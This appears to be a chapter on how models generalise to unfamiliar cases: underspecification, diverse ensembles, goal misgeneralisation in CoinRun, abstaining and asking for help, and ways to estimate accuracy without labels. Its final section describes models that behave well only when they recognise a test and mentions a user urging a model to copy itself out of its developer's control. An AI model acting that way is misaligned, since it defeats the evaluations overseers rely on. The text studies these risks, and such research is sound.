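D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in image networks by training 50 copies of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which affects details such as the starting weights. Their accuracy on ordinary test pictures was almost identical, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, average accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large.

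They also used ObjectNet, a set of pictures of familiar kinds of object in unusual positions and settings. Two networks from the group disagreed on about 25% of ordinary pictures of the same kinds of object and 51% of the ObjectNet pictures. Disagreement was therefore higher on the unfamiliar pictures, as it should be if it is a good warning sign.

Agreement was much less informative. The networks averaged 26% accuracy on ObjectNet, so two of them could both be right on at most 26% of the pictures, but they agreed on 49%. They therefore gave the same wrong answer on at least 23% of the pictures, nearly half of those they agreed on.

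Calibration can be underspecified too. In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained networks to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random seed. Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration on images from the four types of camera in the training data, but clearly differed on a fifth type. Only 287 test images came from that type, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, a hospital that checked calibration only on the familiar cameras could not have told the two networks apart.

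### Why an ordinary ensemble can miss the problem

The usual way to use disagreement is to train several networks separately, called an ensemble, and average their probabilities. If half the networks are sure of "waterbird" and half are sure of "landbird", the average is close to 50% for each. D'Amour and colleagues note that ensembles have proved effective at detecting unfamiliar inputs and lowering confidence on them.

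But changing the random seed only produces the kinds of rule that training tends to find. If networks generally learn the background rule because the background is easier to extract, every member of the ensemble may learn it. The members will then agree on the wrong label for the gull in the forest, and the ensemble's confidence in that label will be high.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, tested this on a version of Waterbirds without the exceptions, so that the background predicted every training label. An ensemble of two networks was 34.8% accurate on its worst group. Using some labelled pictures from the new setting to choose the better network raised this only to 36.0%; labels can't help much in choosing between two networks if neither has learned to go by the bird.

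Ensembles can also fail on new classes. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (Lu, Osband and colleagues, 2022) tested ensembles of up to 30 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-O, which contains pictures of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Every answer the networks can give for these pictures is wrong, yet the ensembles were more confident on them, on average, than on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

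ImageNet-O was an unusually hard test, because its pictures were chosen because a ResNet-50 confidently misclassified them. The same ensembles behaved more sensibly on pictures with added noise or blur, where their confidence fell as the damage got worse. But the ImageNet-O result suggests that separately trained networks share many of their confident mistakes, and averaging can't remove a mistake that all the members make.

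### Making the rules disagree

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, deliberately searches for rules that differ. It needs labelled training pictures and unlabelled pictures from the new setting. Suppose the labelled pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand, while the unlabelled ones include some cows on sand and camels on grass. The method then works as follows:

1. One network processes each picture and passes the result to two output layers, called heads, which each give an answer.
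2. Training pushes both heads to name the labelled pictures correctly.
3. On the unlabelled pictures, training also pushes the two heads' answers towards statistical independence, so that one head's answer gives no clue to the other's.
4. A person labels a few of the unlabelled pictures on which the heads disagree most.
5. The head that gets more of these right becomes the classifier.

The third step uses mutual information, which measures how much one head's answer, a, reveals about the other's, b:

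I = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Suppose each head predicts "cow" half the time. I is 1 bit whether the heads always agree or always disagree, because in both cases each head's prediction determines the other's. This matters because a head could use the same feature as its partner and still disagree with it by reversing its predictions on the new pictures. When the heads are independent, they disagree on half the pictures and I is 0. A head that always predicted "cow" would also reduce I to 0, so another term in the training loss keeps each head's mix of predictions close to an expected mix, such as the one in the training data.

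On the version of Waterbirds without exceptions, DivDis reached 82.4% on its worst group, compared with 34.8% for the ordinary ensemble. With only four labelled pictures from the new setting, it did better than two other methods did with 128. But on the standard CelebA test, DivDis scored 55.0% on the worst group, while JTT, which gives extra weight to training examples that an earlier network got wrong, scored 81.1%. JTT used group labels to choose its settings, and its score dropped to 40.6% without them.

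DivDis can only separate rules that give different answers on the unlabelled pictures. If every cow in the new setting also stands on grass, the animal rule and the background rule still agree, so DivDis cannot separate them. Independence may also be the wrong target. Suppose 90% of the animals in the new setting stand on their usual ground. A perfect animal rule and a perfect background rule would then agree on 90% of the pictures, which gives about 0.53 bits of mutual information when cows and camels are equally common. The training penalty would push the heads away from this pair of rules, which is the pair the method is meant to find.

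Pagliardini and co-workers developed a similar method at about the same time. In *Agree to Disagree* (2022), they train the models one after another. The first learns from the labelled data in the ordinary way. The second learns from the same data, but its training loss has an extra term:

loss on labelled cases + α × agreement with the first model on unlabelled cases

A larger α pushes the second model more strongly towards a different rule. With several classes, repeating the procedure can build a larger ensemble.

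Either method could supply a measure of confidence. If one model assigns a 99% probability to an animal being a cow and the other assigns 99% to it being a camel, averaging their predictions gives about 50% for each. Lee and colleagues mainly use the disagreement to choose which pictures to label, which is probably the better use when someone is available to label them.

### The coin at the end of the level

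Rival rules can also be rival goals when training leaves the goal ambiguous. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* (2026) describes a 2022 demonstration of this by Langosco and co-workers in CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent (here, a program that chooses moves) earns a reward for reaching a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and carried on to the right-hand wall.

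The agent could still jump over gaps and avoid enemies, so it had kept its skills but used them for the wrong goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. "Get the coin" and "go to the right" had earned the same rewards in training, so the rewards gave the agent no information about which goal its designers intended.

ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation") is an attempt to find both goals. The agent explores levels where the coin has moved, but receives no rewards there. The algorithm then reinterprets the original training data and produces two reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for going right. The agent can then act cautiously by pursuing both goals, or it can show a person two pictures, each with a high score under one of the reward functions, and ask which one deserves the reward.

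ACE's developers compared these agents with a simple one that only runs and jumps to the right. The standard agent got the coin slightly more often than the simple one. The cautious ACE agent beat the simple agent by twice the standard agent's margin, and the ACE agent that had received one answer from a person beat it by more than four times that margin. For example, if the simple agent succeeded on 50% of levels and the standard agent on 55%, the cautious agent would succeed on 60% and the one that asked on over 70%.

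All these claims come from the developers, so they need independent confirmation. CoinRun is also a favourable test, because it has only two likely goals and an agent can pursue both by fetching the coin and then going to the wall. An agent can't be cautious in this way when the goals conflict.

One reader of the results argued that goal misgeneralisation may not be very dangerous. The reader reasoned that an AI system must be good at science to improve itself, and that such a system would notice both hypotheses about its goal and find a way to test them. But a system that can test hypotheses won't necessarily use that ability to find out what its designers wanted. An agent that has learned to go right could understand that its designers wanted it to get the coin and still go right.

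### When the shortcut is the better guide

When two rules disagree, it may seem safest to ignore the shortcut. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Based Model Selection*, show that this can make a model less accurate. They compared an ordinary classifier, which relied partly on the background, with a more robust one trained with JTT:

| Waterbirds test pictures | Ordinary classifier | Robust classifier |
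|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 96.7% | 93.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 99.2% | 95.4% |
| Landbird on water | 76.1% | 86.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 76.8% | 87.6% |

The ordinary classifier was about 3.8 percentage points better on the usual combinations and about 10.7 points worse on the unusual ones. It would therefore be more accurate overall if fewer than about 26% of the pictures had an unusual background. Which classifier is better depends on where people use it, and the other one would still suit anyone who cares mainly about unusual combinations, such as gulls in forests.

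Chen and colleagues' method chooses between classifiers without any labels from the new setting. It first calibrates each classifier on familiar pictures. It then sorts the new pictures into groups of about 50 similar ones and, for each group, uses whichever classifier is more confident on average. On Waterbirds, its accuracy averaged 91.7% across test sets with different mixtures of backgrounds, compared with 90.7% for the robust classifier alone and 87.2% for the ordinary one.

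The gain over the robust classifier is small and depends on the grouping. When the method chose a classifier for each picture separately, its accuracy was 90.4%, the same as when the classifiers' logits were averaged. On a text dataset, grouping did not help, because the groups did not separate the relevant kinds of case. Chen and colleagues warn against using the method when the shortcut is a protected attribute such as race or gender.

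Averaging can work well if the shortcut merely disappears. In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) calibrated a standard and a robust model on familiar data, then averaged their probabilities. Across 11 natural shifts, accuracy on shifted data averaged 65.2% for the standard models, 72.3% for the robust ones and 74.5% for the combinations. The combinations were also the most accurate on familiar data.

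Suppose the robust model gives a gull a 70% chance of being a waterbird. If the background contains no useful clue, the standard model may give 50%. The average is 60%, so the answer is still right. If the background is misleading and the standard model gives only 10%, the average falls to 40% and the answer is wrong. The two models' disagreement would have been a good reason to abstain. In practice, Kumar and colleagues found that the combination did worse than the robust model alone on datasets where the shortcut pointed to the wrong answer after the shift.

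### Asking for help

Plaut's research agenda is about what an AI system should do when it recognises that it is uncertain or in an unfamiliar situation. He argues that such situations are inevitable, because no training can cover everything a system might meet, and that some are truly ambiguous. Suppose a robot has learned to make coffee on an uncluttered counter, and one day there is a vase in the way. Its training doesn't show whether breaking the vase is good, bad or unimportant. People can't supervise every robot all the time, so Plaut wants the robot to ask for help when it needs it, and to take a safe action, such as doing nothing, until help arrives.

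He and his co-workers tested this on CoinRun. At any moment, the agent could hand over to a mentor that knew to go for the coin, and the mentor then played the rest of the level. They compared different ways of deciding when to ask with the simplest possible one, which is to ask at random at the start of a share p of the levels. The average score is then

(1 − p) × agent's score + p × mentor's score

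A useful warning sign should do better than this for the same number of requests. Ensemble disagreement and two versions of SVDD, a method for detecting unusual inputs, did not. Plaut suggests that moving a small coin is a much subtler change than these methods usually have to detect. The ensemble may also have failed because all its members had learned to go right and so agreed with each other.

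Two simple methods worked best. In one, the agent asked for help when its most probable move had a low probability. In the other, it asked with a fixed small probability at every step. If that probability is 0.1%, an agent that finishes a level in 50 steps has about a 5% chance of asking, while one that is stuck for 1,000 steps has a 63% chance. Random asking helps because agents that reach the wrong wall stay there, but Plaut points out that it works only because going to the wall is harmless. If the wrong goal had been dangerous, the request would often have come too late.

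The agenda also includes mathematical results about irreversible mistakes. If one door leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and another leads to 0 forever, an agent can't learn by trial and error which to choose, because a wrong choice is final. Plaut and co-workers proved that an agent with a mentor can still do well if what it learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. As the number of steps T grows, both the agent's average shortfall from the mentor's performance and the share of steps on which it asks for help tend to zero. If the agent made √T requests, for instance, it would ask on 1% of the first 10,000 steps but only 0.1% of the first million.

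Liaw and Plaut proved a related result for an agent without a mentor. At each step, the agent can act, or abstain and receive a reward of 0. It can rely on two assumptions. Acting is worthwhile in fully familiar situations, and the reward can't change faster than some rate L as situations become less familiar. If the reward is 1 in a familiar situation and L is 2, the reward can't be negative within a distance of 0.5, and at a distance of 3 it can't be below −5. The agent can therefore explore nearby situations with limited losses and abstain in distant ones. Over time, its average reward approaches the best possible.

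Both proofs assume that the agent can measure similarity perfectly, which is a demanding assumption. In CoinRun, for example, moving the coin changes what the agent should do but alters only a few pixels, so a measure based on pixels would rate the new level as familiar. A suitable measure has to reflect which differences matter for the goal, and the agent could not learn that from the training rewards.

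Language models can act cautiously by quitting a task. Plaut and co-workers gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks involving tools, and another language model scored the results from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Telling the models exactly when they should quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Telling them just that they could quit raised safety by 0.17. But the experiment didn't test a general reminder to be safe, so some of the improvement may not be due to the option of quitting.

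Plaut accepts that asking for help becomes impractical if there are too many agents for each supervisor. Suppose 1,000 agents each make 100 decisions a day, and 1% of the decisions need help. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would produce 5,850 requests a day, of which only 900 would be necessary. If one person can answer 200 requests a day, the agents need about 29 supervisors. A higher threshold would reduce the number of requests but miss more of the decisions that need help.

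The amount of help an agent needs also depends on the kind of help it requests. In the CoinRun experiments with a mentor, the agent learned nothing from one level to the next, so it had to request help again each time. ACE instead uses feedback on which goal is right, and DivDis typically uses 16 labels to choose between its two heads. Making that choice once can settle every later case with the same ambiguity, if the right rule is among those the model has found.

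## How to test whether reliability on distant cases can be trusted

Before people rely on a model, they need some idea of how often it will be wrong. Suppose a bird classifier labels 300 test photographs without a mistake. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean score would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A clean score on 300 cases therefore puts the failure rate below about 1%, at 95% confidence. For other numbers of cases, setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives a simple rule:

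p ≈ 3 / n

Here n is the number of cases without a failure, and p is the upper limit on the failure rate. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 such cases.

The rule assumes that the cases are independent. Three hundred frames from one video of one gull provide little more evidence than a single photograph. The limit also applies only to the distribution that the cases came from. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 40% of waterbirds on land and makes no other errors. Under the Waterbirds training proportions, its failure rate is about 0.5%, so it has roughly a one-in-four chance of making no errors on 300 random pictures, but its failure rate is 40% in a park where every bird is a gull on grass.

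### Holding out a whole domain

The most direct way to imitate a distant case is to leave an entire hospital, camera or country out of the training data and then test the model on it. The model can't have learned that source's peculiarities. The test assumes that future sources will differ from the training data in roughly the way the held-out one does.

The number of hospitals matters more than the number of X-rays when testing a claim about new hospitals. Suppose a model works well at all five held-out hospitals. If it fails at a share p of all hospitals, the chance of five successes is (1 − p)^5, which is 5% when p is about 45%. The model could therefore still fail at almost half of all hospitals. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 successes in a row, and even then only if the hospitals were picked at random. A held-out hospital also becomes less useful as a test if developers use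 it to choose between models. If they train 100 versions and keep the one that does best there, they have in effect trained on it.

Holding out the wrong kind of domain can lead to the wrong conclusion. In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) compared ways of predicting how much accuracy an image network would lose on new pictures. They grouped shifts with known similarities so that the shifts they tested on would be new. When they tuned the methods on some kinds of artificial damage and tested them on others, nearly all the methods beat a simple baseline. One of the best was Fréchet distance, which compares the network's features on the two sets of pictures. But on natural shifts, such as sketches and video frames, Fréchet distance did not beat the baseline, and only the three methods the paper proposed did.

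*Broadening the training set for alignment*, a post by a former neural-network researcher, argues that dividing cases into familiar and unfamiliar is too coarse. It compares the training data to an island. If a network has learned to recognise forks with three and five tines, a four-tined fork is in a lake, surrounded by training data. A six-tined fork is in a bay, because only its number of tines is unusual. A two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table is far out at sea. A good score on cases like the four-tined fork is weak evidence of reliability on cases like the wooden one, so a test result should come with a description of how the held-out cases differ from the training data.

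### Building conflict probes

A held-out domain usually differs from the training data in many ways, so it is hard to tell why a model failed on it. A conflict probe changes one thing, so that a core feature and a shortcut feature point to different answers. Researchers then count how often the model follows each feature.

The error rate this count implies for a particular use depends on how often the features conflict there. Suppose a classifier follows the background on 40% of the test pictures in which bird and background conflict. If they conflict in 5% of the pictures people use it on, these conflicts cause errors on 2% of all pictures. If they conflict in half the pictures, the figure is 20%. The test pictures also have to resemble the conflicting pictures in use. Networks rely more on a background when it covers more of the picture, so a result from pictures with little background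 may not hold for pictures with more.

The main weakness of conflict probes is that researchers have to know which shortcut to look for. In the financial-advice experiments, for instance, nobody would have built probes for answer length until the researchers noticed that it differed. Editing can also add new features. Pasting a cut-out gull into a forest leaves edges that ordinary photographs don't have, and these may affect the network's output. As a control, the researchers can paste gulls onto pictures of water in the same way and check that accuracy stays high.

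### The error rate among the answers a model keeps

If a model can abstain, its overall accuracy matters less than its accuracy on the cases it answers. A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate on those cases (risk) against the share of cases answered (coverage). Raising the confidence threshold for answering lowers coverage, and it also lowers risk if the model's more confident answers are more often correct.

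Suppose a classifier gets eight out of ten cases right, and answers them in order of confidence, starting with the highest. If its two errors have the lowest confidence, the risk (the share of answered cases it gets wrong) is zero until it answers the ninth case, and reaches 20% at full coverage. The average risk over the ten levels of coverage is about 3%. If the two errors have the highest confidence instead, the average is about 49%, although accuracy is still 80%.

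Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, recommend this average, the area under the risk-coverage curve, as the main measure for any method of detecting a classifier's failures. They point out that AUROC alone can reward a method for making the classifier worse. Suppose one classifier makes 10 errors in 100 cases and its confidence is useless, so its AUROC is 0.5. Another makes 10 errors of the same kind plus 10 obvious ones, all with very low confidence, and its AUROC rises to 0.75. But after it discards the 10 obvious errors, 11% of its remaining answers are wrong, compared with 10% for the first classifier, which discards nothing.

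They also criticise research that claims to be about detecting wrong answers but tests whether a score can detect unusual inputs. In their example, a classifier trained to tell apes from bears is shown an ape of a breed that was not in its training data. If it correctly labels the picture "ape", there is no failure to detect, however unusual the picture is. They compared methods from four research fields on damaged pictures, new subgroups and new classes. Plain softmax confidence, which most of the other methods were meant to improve on, performed best overall.

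A risk-coverage curve is valid only for the cases used to draw it. Raising the threshold worked well on familiar business documents but not on unfamiliar forms. Averaging over the curve can also obscure the risk at the coverage level that matters. A clinic that can review only 10% of its scans needs to know the risk at 90% coverage, and Jaeger and colleagues agree that some uses call for a single point on the curve.

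### Checking that the cases were really new

None of these tests measures generalisation if the "distant" cases were in the training data, because the model may be repeating an answer from memory. For an image network with a known training set, researchers can search for copies and near-copies. Outsiders usually can't do this for large language models, and even a full search for matching text will miss a translated or reworded question.

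Writing new questions after the training data was collected removes exact copies, but the questions may still be familiar, because a new algebra problem may need exactly the same steps as thousands of old ones. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) therefore rates how atypical each test question is, from common to unique. If a model's success falls steeply as questions become more atypical, memory probably explains some of its score. This is weaker evidence than a search of the training data, since the rating is a judgement about what the data is likely to contain.

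### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labelled cases from the new setting are better evidence than any cases made to imitate it, but they can be expensive to obtain. Several methods are designed to estimate a model's accuracy from unlabelled new cases and labelled familiar ones.

The simplest estimate is the model's average confidence, which would equal its accuracy if the model were calibrated. After a shift it usually isn't. Guillory and colleagues found that average confidence was too optimistic, and on natural shifts the estimates were off by 9.2 percentage points on average. They therefore proposed the difference of confidences, which uses the fall in confidence:

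estimated accuracy = accuracy on familiar cases − (average confidence on familiar cases − average confidence on new cases)

Suppose a network has 76% accuracy and 84% average confidence on familiar pictures, and 60% average confidence on new ones. Using average confidence to estimate accuracy on the new pictures gives 60%. The difference of confidences method subtracts the 24-point drop in confidence from the 76% accuracy, which gives 52%. This corrects for the eight points of overconfidence the network already had on familiar pictures. But if its overconfidence rises to 15 points on the new pictures, its true accuracy is 45%, and the 52% estimate is still too high.

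Another version of the method estimates the size of the extra correction from shifts with known labels, such as artificially damaged pictures. It fits a straight line between the fall in confidence and the fall in accuracy on those shifts. If accuracy fell by 1.3 points for every point that confidence fell, the predicted fall in accuracy in the example is about 31 points, which gives the correct accuracy of 45%.

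On natural shifts, the simple version had an average error of 7.2 points and the fitted version 5.0. Assuming no change in accuracy would have given an error of 23 points. The fitted version did much worse on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that researchers collected because they fool image classifiers. Its error was 38.9 points, compared with 47.6 for average confidence. The networks' accuracy was 87 points lower on these photographs than on ordinary ones, which left little room to underestimate it, so errors this large must come mostly from overestimates. Fitting the line on natural shifts instead of artificial ones reduced the fitted version's error to 29.3 points.

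Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, replaced the average with a count. Their method, average thresholded confidence, has three steps:

1. Measure the model's error rate on labelled familiar cases.
2. Choose a confidence threshold so that the share of familiar cases below it equals this error rate.
3. Find the share of new cases below the same threshold, and use it as the estimated error rate.

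If a model gets 10% of familiar cases wrong, the threshold is set at the confidence level that 10% of all familiar cases fall below, which in this example is 62%. If 27% of the new cases fall below 62%, the model's estimated accuracy on the new cases is 73%.

Some answers below the threshold are right and some above it are wrong, but the method still works if these two groups are the same size. Garg and colleagues proved that they are in a simple setting with one core feature and one shortcut, and the bird classifier illustrates why. Suppose the bird's shape contributes between 1 and 9 to the right answer's lead over the wrong one, with all values equally likely. The background adds 5 to this lead when it matches the bird and subtracts 5 when it conflicts.

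The classifier is then wrong on half the conflict pictures, those where the shape contributes less than 5. If the threshold is a gap of 2 between the logits, conflict pictures fall below it when the shape contributes between 3 and 7, which is also half of them. Matching pictures never fall below it, because their gap is at least 6. When 5% of the pictures are conflicts, the error rate and the share below the threshold are both 2.5%. If conflicts rise to 50%, both become 25%, so the share below the threshold is still an exact estimate of the error rate.

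Next, suppose fog limits the shape's contribution to between 1 and 5. The classifier now gets every conflict picture wrong, so with 50% conflicts its error rate is 50%. But only half of the conflict pictures fall below the threshold, as before, so the estimated error rate stays at 25%. Garg and colleagues note that their method overestimates accuracy in this way when the range of the core feature shrinks.

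On natural shifts from ImageNet, their estimates were off by an average of 0.8 points for one network, compared with 5.8 for the simple difference of confidences and 6.0 for average confidence. The estimates were less accurate when the new pictures showed subgroups absent from training, such as new kinds of animal within a known category. Across four datasets, average errors ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points for new subgroups, compared with 4.2 to 10.3 for familiar ones. The other methods did even worse on the new subgroups.

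### Agreement between networks

A third method ignores confidence and compares the answers of several networks. Without labels from the new setting, nobody can draw the straight line that often links accuracy before and after a shift. But Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that agreement between pairs of networks usually follows almost the same line. Their method works as follows:

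1. Measure each network's accuracy on labelled familiar cases.
2. For every pair of networks, measure how often their answers agree on familiar cases and on new ones.
3. Convert these shares to standard deviations on a bell curve, and fit a straight line to them.
4. Use the line to turn each network's accuracy on familiar cases into an estimate for the new ones.

For the re-creation of CIFAR-10, the agreement line had a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. An accuracy of 95% corresponds to 1.645 standard deviations, which the line converts to 1.205, or 88.6%. The line through the networks' actual accuracies gives 87.9%, so the estimate is less than one percentage point too high.

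Baek and colleagues also developed a more accurate version that uses each network's own agreement with the others on the new cases. On eight shifts where agreement followed a line, its average error was between 0.3 and 3.9 percentage points. This table shows the average errors, also in percentage points, of this version and the other methods on four of the ten datasets in their comparison. The difference of confidences method is shown in its simple version.

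| New pictures | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Thresholded confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-creation of CIFAR-10 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Later satellite pictures | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Tumour images from a new hospital | 13.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 5.5 |
| Wild animals at new locations | 4.5 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 5.0 |

In the last two rows, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line closely. Agreement can be measured without labels, so someone using the method could have seen that it didn't follow a line closely and known to distrust the estimates. The other methods have no such check. Baek and colleagues say their method outperforms the others even when there is no line, but average confidence did slightly better on the wild animals.

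The method can use saved copies from different stages of a single training run instead of many separately trained networks. With these copies, its average error was 2.2 points on the CIFAR-10 re-creation and 3.6 on a re-creation of ImageNet. But the match between the two lines seems to hold only for neural networks, and Baek and colleagues leave the reason for it to future research, so it is hard to predict under which shifts it will fail.

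### Why every estimate needs an assumption

Garg and colleagues proved that no method of estimating accuracy from unlabelled cases can work for every shift. Unlabelled cases show how often each kind of input occurs, but not which answers are right. If two different links between inputs and answers fit the same data, a model's accuracy can depend on which link is true, and the data can't be used to tell which one is.

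Suppose a clinic diagnoses flu in everyone with a fever. At first, half its patients have flu. Fever occurs in 90% of those with flu and 30% of those without, so 60% of all patients have a fever and the clinic is right 80% of the time. Later, 84% of its patients have a fever.

One explanation is an epidemic. If 90% of patients now have flu, and flu causes fever as often as before, then 84% will have a fever, and the clinic's accuracy will rise to 88%. Another explanation is that the receptionist has started sending home people without a fever. A patient with a fever is then as likely to have flu as before, and accuracy falls to 77%. The fever records are identical, so no method that relies on them alone can estimate accuracy correctly in both cases. The clinic has to know why its patients changed, or test some of them for flu.

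The same problem affects the check on agreement. If a new user gets the same messages as everyone else but considers newsletters spam, any set of spam filters will agree exactly as often on the new inbox as on the old ones. The agreement figures will form a perfect line and predict no loss of accuracy, however many newsletters the filters get wrong. So a straight line is good evidence only if the right answers have stayed the same.

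These estimators are probably most useful as warnings. A large predicted fall in accuracy is a good reason to collect labels, but labels are still needed when the predicted fall is small. If a random sample of 300 labelled cases from the new setting contains no errors, the 1% limit on the error rate holds there without any assumption about the shift.

### Checking how a model reached its answer

The estimators above apply to a whole set of cases. To catch individual errors, one can check inside the model whether it still uses the method that worked on familiar cases. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta, in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*.

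One of their tasks involves sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary". Earlier research had found that language models solve such tasks by working out whether the answer is the first or the second name, and then producing the name in that position. Huang and colleagues use this knowledge in four steps:

1. Find the part of the model's internal activity that represents the position. They do this by swapping parts between pairs of familiar sentences until the answers change as expected.
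2. Give the model a new sentence and record this part of its activity. Suppose the model answers "Mary", the first name.
3. Insert the recorded activity into familiar sentences with different names, such as Anna and Tom.
4. Count how often the model now gives the first name in those sentences. The higher the share, the more likely it is that "Mary" was right.

If the model reached "Mary" in some other way, the recorded activity may not represent "first", and inserting it won't reliably produce the first name elsewhere.

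When the sentences contained names from another language, the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 83%. The causal method separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the best measure of the model's confidence. In another task, the model had to say whether a price lay within a range. When the currency symbol changed, the causal method reached 0.856 and the best confidence measure reached 0.631. A probe trained to predict errors from the activity at the end of the prompt dropped from 0.955 on familiar prices to 0.627. The causal method did best in eight of ten shifted tests.

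The causal method's advantage was smaller when researchers knew less about how the model solves the task. On general exam questions, confidence was slightly better before any shift, by 0.810 to 0.785. With distracting text added, the causal method was better by only 0.810 to 0.770. On an instruction-following task, confidence was better for longer prompts. All the shifts were fairly mild, because Huang and colleagues deliberately changed only details that should not affect the answer.

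A more basic limit is that the method only shows whether the model is still doing what it did on familiar cases, which may no longer be the right thing to do. In the game where an agent learned to go right because the coin was always there, the agent's internal mechanism for going right would probably still work perfectly after someone moved the coin, so the method would wrongly predict success.

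### Predicting success from a task's demands

Zhou and colleagues predict success from the question, without looking inside the model. They wrote 18 scales for the demands a question can make, each running from 0 to "5 or more". Eleven measure abilities such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's beliefs, and five measure knowledge of different fields. The other two are atypicality and volume. Volume accounts for questions that are hard only because they are long. For example, someone who gets single additions right 95% of the time will get all ten in a set right only about 60% of the time.

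In the resulting method, called ADeLe, a language model rates each question on the scales. Researchers then run the system being studied on thousands of rated questions, and train a small predictor to estimate the system's chance of success from the ratings and from how easily someone could guess the answer. In a simplified example from the paper, a system has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a new question requires 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail, because the question requires level 4 on the second ability and the system has only level 2.

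The rated set contains 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models and report that their own predictions were better than those of methods based on the text of the questions, especially for new tasks and new benchmarks. Holding out whole benchmarks is the right way to test the claim about new benchmarks, but the relevant sample size is then the number of benchmarks. There are only 20, according to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which draws on ADeLe.

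The scales are fixed in advance. Many earlier methods derived a set of abilities from the scores of a particular group of models, so the abilities could change whenever the group did. The *ADELE technical blog* defends fixed scales by arguing that a moderate number of basic abilities can describe what all cognitive tasks have in common. If so, a task can be distant from everything in the training data and still make familiar demands.

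The weakness is that the scales describe difficulty in terms people understand, and models sometimes fail for other reasons. Llama-2 got only one of the two nearly identical football questions right, but both would presumably have the same ratings, so the predictor would give them the same chance of success. It could still be well calibrated if that chance were about 50%, but it wouldn't help the user decide which answer to trust.

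### When a model can recognise a test

Every test so far assumes that the model behaves the same way in real use. If a model can tell a test from real use, moving from one to the other is a distribution shift, and the model's behaviour can change in response. This can happen without any intention to deceive, since test questions are often tidier than real requests and training may have linked tidy questions with careful answers.

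Suppose a system does something harmful in 5% of real cases but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 98% of tests. It would fail only 0.1% of tests (5% of the 2% it doesn't recognise), so it would have a 74% chance of passing 300 test cases without a failure. Adding more cases of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the 0.1% rate, not the 5% rate in real use.

Testers can build their cases from records of real use, then measure how well the model distinguishes the test cases from real ones. An AUROC near 0.5, which is chance level, would be reassuring, although a model might be able to tell them apart without reporting it. Testers can also monitor the model in real use, but its failures there have real consequences.

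Realistic cases are hardest to build for rare, high-stakes decisions. *Broadening the training set for alignment* gives the example of a user who argues convincingly that a model should help to copy itself out of its developer's control. The post places most current evaluations near the edge of the training distribution and suggests training models on many varied decisions like this one. Training would make some of these decisions familiar, so they could no longer test how a model handles unfamiliar cases. Developers would therefore have to keep some types of decision out of training. The post also warns that such training could create false confidence, since a model that reasons well might later reject what it was taught about its goals.

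Some AI alignment researchers object to any safety plan that depends on untested generalisation to distant cases. For example, developers may train a model on behaviour that people can check and trust it to behave equally well where they can't. They may also train one model to explain another's internal activity, using questions with known answers, even though the explanations are most valuable for questions whose answers nobody knows. On this view, a plan should avoid relying on such generalisation, show that it relies on it less than rival plans do, or test it directly and in depth.

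Others reply that the case for rejecting every such plan in advance would also have ruled out training language models. Enough good examples gave those models broad abilities that few people could have justified expecting beforehand. This is a fair objection to a ban but a weaker one to testing, because people could check those abilities. Someone can notice if a model learns a false rule about logarithms and gets the calculations for a bridge wrong, but there may be no such signal if it learns to please people when it should be helping them.

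Researchers could test the explaining model directly by training it on all but one type of question they can answer, then measuring its accuracy on the type left out. Repeating this with types that are less and less like the training questions would show how quickly accuracy falls with distance. Questions that nobody can answer have no labels. Garg and colleagues' result implies that any estimate of accuracy on them depends on an assumption about how they differ from the questions people can check.
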